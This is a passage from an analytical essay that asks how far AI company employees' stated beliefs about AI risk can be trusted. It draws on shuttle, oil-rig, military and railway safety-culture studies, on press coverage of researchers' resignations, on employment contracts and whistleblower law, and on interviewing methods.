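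The engineers interviewed described drawbacks and limits of using Claude, not just its benefits. They worried about losing their skills and talking less with colleagues, and one felt they came to work every day "to put myself out of a job". More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20 per cent of their work. One engineer feared that losing coding skills would make it harder to supervise AI safely, a concern the company might well want to know about.

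But these are criticisms of the technology and its effects, which a loyal Anthropic employee can make without embarrassment. Because the study was about daily work, there was little reason to ask whether managers ignore warnings or release models too early. Employees would find it much harder to make those criticisms to a colleague without anonymity, and the company would also decide whether to publish them. The study shows that staff will tell their employer about some unwelcome effects of its product, but it gives little idea of what they would say about its decisions.

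In August 2026, Anthropic polled a much larger group, 1,334 of its staff. Of these, 91 per cent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults in a separate survey, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Staff may know more about what is coming, or they may share both the optimism and the fears of their leaders. In the same poll, 95 per cent of staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year, a forecast that outsiders can soon check.

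## How did insiders' stated beliefs compare with accidents in other hazardous industries?

Nobody can yet check most of what Anthropic's staff believe about catastrophe, although outsiders will soon know whether they were right about hiring. Researchers have compared what insiders said about safety with what went wrong in space flight, oil production, military aviation and railways. These cases are few and imperfect, but they show how far well-informed people can misjudge their own organisation.

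### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from as high as roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to as low as 1 in 100,000 among management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have expected to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

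NASA's shuttle programme, which ended in 2011, lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39 per cent; at 1 in 100,000, about one in a million. Accounts of NASA's official figure differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (1996), the agency's director of shuttle operations recalled it as 1 in 10,000. Even at that level, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 1 in 11,000.

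Feynman got his estimates from documents and conversations. Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for public safety at launches, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, had failed. Allowing for better parts and inspection, he put the shuttle's chance of failure at about 1 in 100. Senior NASA officials told him it was 1 in 100,000 and that he could leave the explosives off.

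The officials objected to comparing the shuttle with uncrewed rockets. They also had some reason to distrust calculated odds. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, a study for the Apollo programme had put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5 per cent, but NASA went on to do it six times.

Feynman (1987) described how he collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines. He asked NASA's Marshall centre if he could talk to some engineers without their managers, but managers came anyway. During the meeting, he asked three engineers and a manager called Lovingood to write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When questioned, he said he was 100 per cent confident "minus epsilon", and gave epsilon, the chance of failure,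 as 1 in 100,000.

The appendix gives the Marshall engineers' figure as 1 in 300 and adds estimates from other people. The last column of the table shows the chance, under each estimate, that the engines would have caused no losses in 135 flights.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure ending a flight | Chance of no such loss in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
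| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The engines never destroyed a shuttle. Challenger was lost because a booster joint failed, and Columbia was lost in 2003 because foam insulation had damaged its wing. The flight record therefore shows that management's figure for the whole shuttle was wrong, but it doesn't show whose estimate for the engines was right. NASA also improved the engines over the years, so the record is an even weaker test of what people thought in 1986.

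Management gave the same estimate, a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, for the engines alone and for the whole shuttle. These estimates are inconsistent, because the shuttle had many other parts that could fail and so must have been more dangerous than its engines alone. Using the same number for both suggests that nobody had calculated it.

Feynman estimated the risk from the shuttle's engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so the risk was 500 / 250,000, or 1 in 500 per engine. A shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he would not put the risk to a flight below 1 in 500, even before adding problems engineers already knew about.

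### Why position mattered

All of these people worked on the same programme, and Lovingood had trained as an engineer, but their jobs gave them different information and different reasons to be confident. The Marshall engineers dealt with cracked turbine blades, while senior managers had to defend the programme's budget and schedule. The Rocketdyne engineers also knew the engines well, but their estimate was about one-thirtieth of Marshall's, perhaps because their company had built the engines. The independent engineer had the least at stake and gave the highest estimate. With so few people, this pattern could be a coincidence.

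The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because cold would stiffen their rubber rings. The engineers' manager, Lund, agreed until someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering hat. He then approved the launch.

In the appendix, Feynman suggested that management might have exaggerated to protect NASA's funding, or might have sincerely believed its figure because it barely communicated with the engineers. His 1987 account combined these ideas. In it, NASA had to promise Congress a cheap, reliable shuttle that could fly often, and senior people preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties so that they could make those promises more honestly. Feynman admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong and that he had forgotten their reasons. If he was right, an interviewer could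 meet a manager who sincerely believes what they say but has avoided finding out more.

Managers who had nothing to promote could also be wrong because they were far from the work. The man in charge of assembling the boosters told Feynman that he had reprimanded workers for ignoring the manual when they forced a rocket section back into shape. The foreman said that the workers had followed the manual and that nobody had reprimanded them. Feynman checked the manual and found that it did include the procedure they had used.

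Managers and engineers agreed in some parts of the shuttle program. Feynman found that those responsible for the flight software communicated well and kept to their standards. A separate team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious.

### Snorre Alpha

In 2004, gas blew out of the seabed beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation. Nobody was hurt, but Norway's regulator considered it one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian continental shelf. Staff had completed a safety survey the year before, and the researcher Stian Antonsen compared their answers with two investigations of the blowout. *Human Factors* (2020), a paper from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, summarises the comparison.

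| Subject | What the survey indicated in 2003 | What investigators found after the blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Rigorous | Missing or poorly understood |
| Rules | Staff followed them | Staff routinely broke them |
| Communication about safety | Strong | Poor |
| Priorities | Safety | Production targets |
| Incidents | Staff reported them and the company learned from them | Many went unreported, and the company made little use of the rest |

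Antonsen thought the investigations were more likely to be right. According to a later study of a helicopter squadron, he reasoned that organisations investigate accidents more thoroughly than they survey their staff because they badly want to prevent another accident.

NOPSEMA suggests two reasons why honest staff might give such favourable answers. People like to think of themselves as good employees, so they may forget breaking a rule to meet a production target or failing to report a hazard they saw. They may also describe their organisation's stated values instead of what happens at work. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't show which applied on Snorre Alpha, or whether some staff didn't trust the survey.

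### The helicopter squadron

In *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) were able to repeat Antonsen's comparison with a more detailed survey. In September 2013, 31 of the 76 pilots and crew members in a Dutch air force squadron answered questions about its safety culture, the shared habits and assumptions that affect how safely people work. For each question, they chose the most accurate of five descriptions, each representing a stage of maturity from "pathological" (the lowest) to "generative" (the highest). The descriptions were in random order and did not name the stages.

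In October, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing to a parking spot. The researchers, who took no part in the official investigation, matched its findings to the same five stages. On most subjects, staff had described a more mature culture than the investigators did. Half had said they routinely shared their mistakes, and 73 per cent had said that watching one another for stress or fatigue was part of the job. Before the collision, an argument over where to park had irritated the co-pilot, who noticed the post but said nothing because it seemed far enough away.

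Staff and investigators agreed that employees were free to make their own decisions about safety. In the survey, 87 per cent had said that every employee could judge what was safe and act on it. The crew did so when they rejected the parking spot that a ground guide had chosen, because it looked too tight, and parked elsewhere without the guide's help. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey "inversely" predicted safety, since qualities that it rated as mature contributed to the accident. The staff had described their freedom accurately, but it was a mistake to assume that more freedom would make them safer.

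The survey also contained warnings. When asked about learning from incidents, 39 per cent of staff, the largest group, said that nothing changed after a safety report. The investigators found that another of the air force's helicopters had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. Thirty-two per cent of staff said that people broke rules when it helped the mission. The researchers used the most common answer to each item as their main measure, which makes minority answers like this one easy to overlook.

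The comparison has other weaknesses. One crew's behaviour on one afternoon may not represent a squadron of 76, and we don't know whether that crew had answered the survey. The researchers also had to decide which stage each finding belonged to, and they labelled several moments of distraction "pathological", although even a careful crew can get distracted.

### The Norwegian railway

*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes a case that depends much less on an accident. The risk consultancy DNV, where Rolfsen worked, assessed Norway's rail administration in 2010 and 2011. About three quarters of staff completed anonymous questionnaires, and DNV conducted more than 200 interviews of about 70 minutes each.

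In the questionnaires, employees gave the organisation high marks for reporting incidents, but in the interviews they explained that they reported technical faults and other organisations' mistakes, not their own or their colleagues'. They considered it disloyal to report a colleague, and they feared punishment. The questionnaire answers were partly accurate, since employees did report many incidents, but they gave no sign that employees left out the ones that could have taught the organisation most about human error.

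Managers also gave much better answers to questions that contained the word "safety" than to questions about safety that didn't use it. When DNV asked them why, a typical reply was that the word set off "organisational reflexes". The questions covered different subjects, so the word may not explain the whole difference. One interviewee, when asked what would cause Norway's next big rail accident, replied that it "must be something induced by nature".

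As DNV was finishing the first round of interviews, a simple misunderstanding sent empty freight wagons rolling out of control from a yard in Oslo down to the harbour, killing three people.

A year later, the questionnaire scores had risen on almost every subject. But most interviewees outside management struggled to name any change in their daily work, and they still described the same reluctance to report mistakes. Recorded incidents had risen sharply, mainly because the administration had merged several sources into one database. Rolfsen attributes the higher scores to the attention managers had been giving to safety. DNV also sells interviews, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that questionnaires are not enough, but the explanation for the rise in recorded incidents does not depend on anyone's opinion of the method.

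### How much hindsight explains

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. Investigators of an accident know the outcome and are looking for faults, so they may treat an ordinary shortcut as a sign of a bad culture. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum investigations, warns that blaming a poor culture can also end the search for causes too early. Investigators might have found many of the same faults if they had examined Snorre Alpha just as thoroughly in a year without a blowout, or if they had examined installations that never had a serious incident.

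Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues say they minimized hindsight bias by using every finding in the accident report. This prevents them from picking only the findings that suit their argument, but it can't remove any bias already in the report.

Studying only accidents at organisations with good safety survey scores can also be misleading. Suppose 100 organisations do well in a survey and 100 do badly, and the next year two of the first group and six of the second have a serious accident. The survey would be useful, because organisations with bad scores would have three times the risk. But a researcher who studied only the two accidents in the first group would conclude that it was worthless. Larger studies do find a link between survey scores and injury rates, but it is weak, with correlations of around 0.3 according to NOPSEMA. NOPSEMA also found no convincing evidence that the surveys predict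 major accidents, which have different causes from everyday injuries.

A single accident is also weak evidence about a probability. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one shuttle in its first 25 flights, so the loss of Challenger was not very surprising given the engineers' estimates. *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) complained that, after the accident, people talked as if Challenger had been certain to fail and the earlier flights certain to succeed.

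NASA's later estimates may also reflect some hindsight. A 2011 newspaper report on the website collectSPACE puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each flight from then until Challenger. If these figures are right, even the engineers had been far too optimistic, but NASA would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger safely. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who knew what had failed may have overestimated the early risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimates that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after the accidents exposed its main causes. The overall record of 1 in 68 is therefore an average of more and less dangerous periods.

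Hindsight could also have affected the engineers' answers, because they wrote their estimates for Feynman after Challenger exploded. Some might have given a lower estimate a month before the launch.

It can't explain evidence from before the accident. A NASA budget official had written a year earlier that engineers knew of a problem with the seals. A NASA briefing had called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" and then, further down the same page, said it was safe to keep flying. It was also clear without an accident that estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 could not both be right. The contrast between the railway's questionnaires and interviews also holds up well, because both came from the same organisation at the same time.

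### What carries over to AI

The railway is the closest match for interviews with AI company staff about their daily work. Employees who say they report problems may mean only the problems that don't embarrass anyone. Feynman's complaint about the rubber rings also applies. Hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights, and officials took each safe landing as evidence that the damage was acceptable. When one ring had burned a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, they claimed a "safety factor of three", although the design allowed for no burning. An AI company could start to accept a worrying test result in the same way, because it has released several models with that result and nothing terrible has happened.

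The numbers carry over to AI much less well. Ullian could draw on a record of thousands of rocket launches, but no comparable record supports a 10 per cent estimate of extinction from AI. AI models also change faster than the shuttle did, whose computers had stayed the same for about fifteen years. A company may replace its best model within months, and the old model's good record is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

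The shuttle is also a poor guide to who will be too optimistic about AI risk. NASA's managers needed to convince Congress that the shuttle was safe, whereas loyal staff at some AI companies may lean towards higher estimates of the danger. An outsider who assumed that insiders play down danger could therefore raise a company's estimate of extinction risk when it was already too high, even if the company was too confident about its own tests.

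## What do AI company staff tell journalists, and what do they say after resigning?

Field interviewed 11 current and former researchers at frontier AI companies. Journalists have talked to many more. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. Hao describes a company divided between "boomers", who wanted to build AGI quickly, and "doomers", who feared it would destroy humanity, and compares both camps' fervour to religion.

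Journalists can also get closer to the people in charge than most academics could by emailing invitations. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) draws on more than two dozen interviews with Anthropic's chief executive and his friends, colleagues and competitors.

| | Academic interviews | Journalistic interviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Invitations, which most people ignore | Contacts built up over years, and sources who approach the reporter |
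| **Anonymity** | Usually the same promise to everyone | A separate agreement with each source |
| **Checking** | Mostly of how researchers labelled the answers | Documents, other witnesses and the company's reply |
| **Quotations** | Examples of themes, often with counts | Whatever matters most to the story, seldom with counts |
| **Transcripts** | Sometimes public, as with most of Gates's | Almost never public |

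A reporter who hears that a company skipped a safety test usually looks for a document or a second witness, then asks the company to respond. Academics rarely do this, so journalism is often the better source on what happened, but it is worse for judging how common a belief is because readers seldom learn how many people the reporter asked or what the others said.

Readers also usually can't see what a reporter cut, but they can with Jacob Coxon's resignation post, because the original was public. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) leaves out "many" and attributes the rest to OpenAI's staff, so a claim about many employees becomes a claim about all of them.

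### Off the record in San Francisco

In June 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that she had talked to researchers at frontier AI companies for an hour each as a personal project. Some were friends, others acquaintances or strangers, and all spoke off the record.

Sun asked the people she interviewed what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets B grades and rarely thinks about AI. Almost everyone told her they had no idea, and many were afraid there would be few jobs left. The question is clever because companies are unlikely to have an official answer, and because it makes people apply a general forecast to a particular person. But someone who is merely uncertain about the future could also say "I have no idea."

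Sun concluded that the vast majority of people she knew in the industry expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. She also said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone was "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at these companies. When she asked why they kept building AI, the most common answer was that it would eventually cure diseases and make everyone richer. Others thought somebody would build it anyway, and some wanted to own shares before their labour lost its value.

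Outsiders cannot check Sun's account of these conversations, and her respondents may resemble her friends more than the average employee. She also looks for evidence in what people do. A doctoral student at Berkeley told her that about half of their cohort were finishing early to join AI companies, but this is second-hand, and people take well-paid jobs for many reasons. Sun warns that talk of a "permanent underclass" is partly an edgy joke.

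Sun and Coxon differ on whether leaders overstate or understate their concern about AI risk. Sun suggested that an executive might pretend to care about safety to attract researchers who really do. According to CTech, Coxon said that executives and senior researchers may sound measured in public and express more fear in private. Both could be right, since a leader may want to impress recruits and calm the public. To correct for either habit, an outsider would need to know which audience the leader had in mind.

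### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of 2030. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that colleagues had described the next year or two to Coxon as "crunch time for humanity".

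Coxon's resignation was a partial test of whether staff had been hiding these fears to protect their employer. His colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed him, whereas staff hiding such fears would be expected to contradict him or keep quiet. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Marks as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reports that Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

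The three safety researchers did not confirm everything Coxon wrote. Coxon referred to the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger put the risk above 10 per cent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Three researchers also can't speak for a whole company. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks a substantial group of frontier company staff share Coxon's views but is not sure they are a majority. He does not doubt their sincerity, but he thinks life inside the companies, especially Anthropic, distorts people's judgement of technical progress.

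Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Anthropic had still issued no corporate response when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### What does leaving add?

Coxon's resignation revealed almost nothing new about the danger of AI, and he acknowledged that he was not disclosing any secrets about what industry leaders believe, according to Gizmodo. Current AI company staff had already signed the July statement on slowing AI down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey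 in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

Leaving made more difference to what Coxon said about his employers. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, and urged other researchers to reconsider their work. Hubinger, who stayed, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Current employees would find it awkward to publish criticism like Coxon's.

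Leaving also cost Coxon money, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff didn't own any of their shares until they had stayed for six. He still held shares in OpenAI, so criticising that company went against his financial interest. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right about the danger.

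In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. His statement that neither company was acting responsibly is therefore a judgement about taking part in the race. At least in Anthropic's case, it is not a report of a broken safety rule, though a reader who saw only the post could easily have assumed it was.

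David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, and called the company's culture "broken". According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, a Digital Market Reports article, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson probably saw OpenAI's safety work more closely in his job than Coxon saw Anthropic's in four months there. But "broken" could mean that managers ignored test results or that meetings were unpleasant. OpenAI's reply does not show whether Robinson was right, because a company with a poor safety culture might well be strengthening its controls.

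Robinson's complaint resembles one from May 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Complaints from two safety staff at the same company are better evidence than a complaint from one, although Robinson presumably knew what Leike had written. Other resignation statements contain little that can be checked. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril" and said he hoped to study poetry. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, thought Sharma's reasons for leaving had little to do with the AI industry.

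Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg points out that a larger audience does not make Coxon more credible, because people can come to believe even a false claim by hearing it repeatedly. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Such planning is normal for someone who wants a warning to be heard and is not a sign of insincerity.

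### How many are "some employees"?

Staff who stay can also talk to reporters anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Axios published warnings about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that some insiders wanted new training to stop and that employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety. These criticisms are about as severe as Coxon's, so people don't have to resign to make them. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

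Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* adds that the sources described researchers and executives as divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Readers cannot tell from the figure of two dozen sources how many people were on each side.

The next day, Axios published a more controversial story about Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, gave several descriptions of what employees believed. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reposted a follow-up that added another.

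| Where it appeared | What people at Anthropic supposedly think | How many think it |
|---|---|---|
| First story, opening | Humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI | "A common view" |
| First story, further down | Humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority | "A consensus" among "some employees" |
| Follow-up, after Amodei's denial | AI will take over decision-making functions from humans | "Common" |

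The statement in the last row is only a prediction, so an employee who dreads AI taking over most decisions could still agree with it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this distinction when he told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles but that people "don't always think it's good". The first story's headline referred to "surrendering human free will", which goes well beyond giving up some decisions.

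"A consensus among some employees" could describe a group of almost any size. Even if two dozen employees had told Axios that they held the view, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the 1,334 staff Anthropic polled in August. The number who hold it could be much higher or lower, because the sources were "familiar with internal discussions" and may have been describing their colleagues' opinions instead of their own.

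Axios also cited an Anthropic product slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is useful because it is genuine, but it is several years old and whoever wrote that line may have been joking.

Dario Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said turning government over to AI was a terrible idea. He had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

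In a New York Times interview in February, Amodei said that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* says he did not address his earlier remarks. This is not quite right, because he defended in his post a comment about autonomous weapons that Axios had quoted. He did not mention the February remark, though he could say it concerned particular tasks, not government.

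Amodei argued that if he favoured handing government to AI, he would have said so publicly, as he had with other unpopular opinions. His record gives this argument some weight, but he also had a strong reason to deny holding the view, because Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market only the week before (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

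Amodei's denial also covered only his own beliefs. Anthropic's spokesperson had told Axios about Amodei's public remarks and Claude's training, but not about what staff think. He could therefore be sincere even if some of his employees hold the view Axios described. Sun had heard influential people in AI say they did not mind machines making most of society's decisions, but did not think this view was common inside the companies. These accounts are decent evidence that such people exist, but they don't show how many work at Anthropic.

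### Contracts, shares and whistleblower law

Staff at AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements, which still bind them after they leave. A former employee can usually say that colleagues are frightened but may not be able to disclose the test result that frightened them. This may partly explain why people who resign publicly state many beliefs but describe few events that anyone could check.

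Non-disparagement terms ban staff from criticising their employer. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he believed refusing would cost his family most of its wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would remove the terms and release former staff from them, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

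Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Secret agreements of this kind are especially damaging for researchers, who can't tell whether a former employee who says nothing is satisfied or is bound by a contract they can't disclose.

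Shares can influence what former staff say even when no contract restricts it. Those who leave after several years often keep valuable shares, which could lose value if a warning scares investors. Coxon avoided this by leaving Anthropic early. Interviewers can ask former staff whether they still own shares and report the answer without naming them.

The law protects some disclosures, mostly those to authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The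 largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

These protections would not cover most of the statements in this section. The Act does not protect people who go to journalists, and a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not count as a covered employee. A general belief that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would probably not qualify as a specific danger. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which extends to breaches of the EU AI Act from August 2026, is a little broader. It can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

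### Former staff as witnesses

People who have left no longer need their manager's approval to speak publicly, and some leave for that reason. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. But the former employees who speak out are unrepresentative of staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 think it is reckless. In one year, 20 of these critics leave, along with 40 of the other 900. Ten of the critics and one of the others publicly explain why they left. Critics make up 10 per cent of the original staff but 91 per cent of the leavers who speak out.

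The four former company researchers in Field's study had mixed views. They are a useful comparison because a researcher invited them to talk and they had not come to attention by announcing a resignation.

People who resign may also reinterpret their past. They have less reason than loyal staff to defend the company, but they have to justify their decision to leave, and doubts that were vague at the time can seem obvious after quitting over them. Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, then concluded within months that no company could be trusted to build such systems. He may have learned something there, or disappointment may have made his judgement harsher. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because he had never spoken publicly about his fears before, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Messages he wrote during his first weeks at Anthropic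 would be better evidence of what he believed then than anything he says now.

Former and current staff are most convincing about their colleagues' beliefs when they agree, because they have different reasons to distort the truth. Coxon had reason to justify his resignation and Hubinger had reason to protect his job, but both said that people at Anthropic sincerely think AI could kill everyone. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that this belief is correct, because both men formed their views among colleagues who already held it.

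## Which techniques make answers more reliable?

Staff at an AI company may distort their answers out of loyalty, fear or a wish to justify themselves, and a technique that helps with one of these may do nothing about the others. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have somebody in mind while answering, think this person could learn the answer, believe the person prefers a particular answer, and expect a different answer to have bad consequences. For an engineer, this person might be a manager, the interviewer or the engineer themselves. Hiding answers from managers does not help when engineers don't want to admit to themselves that they helped release an unsafe model.

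Much of the practical advice on interviewing powerful people comes from *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants* (Solarino and Aguinis, 2020). They reviewed earlier guidance and wrote to 62 researchers who had published studies based on interviews with executives. Of the 37 who gave usable replies, 30 per cent said that getting honest answers was one of their main difficulties. The replies show what experienced interviewers think works, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

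### Who asks, and who can find out the answer

An interviewer from outside the company reduces the fear that an answer will reach the respondent's manager. Exit interviews, in which employers ask departing staff why they are leaving, show the problem with inside interviewers. König, Richter and Isak surveyed 164 German employees who had left a job for *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*. Of the 67 who had had an exit interview, 81 per cent had talked to their direct supervisor. The paper also describes a 1969 study that found only a weak match between the reasons people gave in exit interviews and those they gave in later questionnaires. The passage of time may explain some of the difference, so the study doesn't prove that outsiders hear the truth.

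Employers may not notice when departing employees answer dishonestly. *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, a small Australian survey by Johns, found that 90 per cent of personnel staff thought departing employees answered honestly. Yet 48 per cent said their organisation put a transcript on the employee's file.

Outsiders know less about the work, and executives often test them. Solarino and Aguinis describe a law firm partner who corrected an interviewer on whether a law's name contained "IIA" or "2A", which left the interviewer feeling deferential. An interviewer who confuses two stages of AI training could lose control in the same way. Outsiders may also have a cause to promote. If a campaign group pays for the study, respondents may exaggerate their worries or refuse to take part, so researchers should tell them who is paying.

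Anonymity addresses the fear of punishment more directly. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study that asked university graduates about poor marks and checked their answers against the university's records. Graduates denied poor marks most often when a person telephoned them, so removing the interviewer helped, but many also denied them online or to an automated phone system.

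Promises of confidentiality have had mixed effects, and Einarsen and Våland's *From research question to research design* says they can even make people more worried. One study of young people suggested that privacy from their parents mattered more to them than broad promises of anonymity, and Einarsen and Våland think employees may feel the same about managers. An interviewer should therefore say exactly what the company will and won't learn, including whether it will know who took part. Interviewers can also show that they keep secrets by refusing to say whom else they have interviewed, as one researcher told Solarino and Aguinis. However, when speakers are anonymous, readers can't judge how much they were in a position to know.

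Giving respondents the right to review their quotations addresses two other fears, that the researcher will misquote them or include a detail that identifies them. Solarino and Aguinis recommend contacting respondents after the interview to check the transcript. This improves accuracy, but it may make respondents either more or less candid, since some will say more if they know they can withdraw it, while others will delete the most informative sentence after thinking about it overnight. A sensible compromise is to let respondents correct mistakes and remove identifying details, and to publish how many passages they withdrew for other reasons.

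### Separating the technology from the employer

Interviewers should avoid asking a single question about "AI risk at your company", because loyalty can push beliefs about the technology and about the employer in different directions. They can ask separately what the technology might do, what the company did, and whether the company acted well. Jacob Coxon, for example, condemned Anthropic's part in the AI race but did not report that it had compromised safety.

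The evidence for separating the subjects is indirect. In Ploeger and Bisel's family reunion experiment, people defended their employer less when the facts were clear, which suggests asking about specific conduct before asking for an overall judgment. Solarino and Aguinis advise leaving contentious questions until respondents are at ease, and warning them before asking a hard one. But separate questions take more time, and early answers may influence later ones. For example, someone who has just described a terrible danger may feel obliged to add that their employer takes it seriously.

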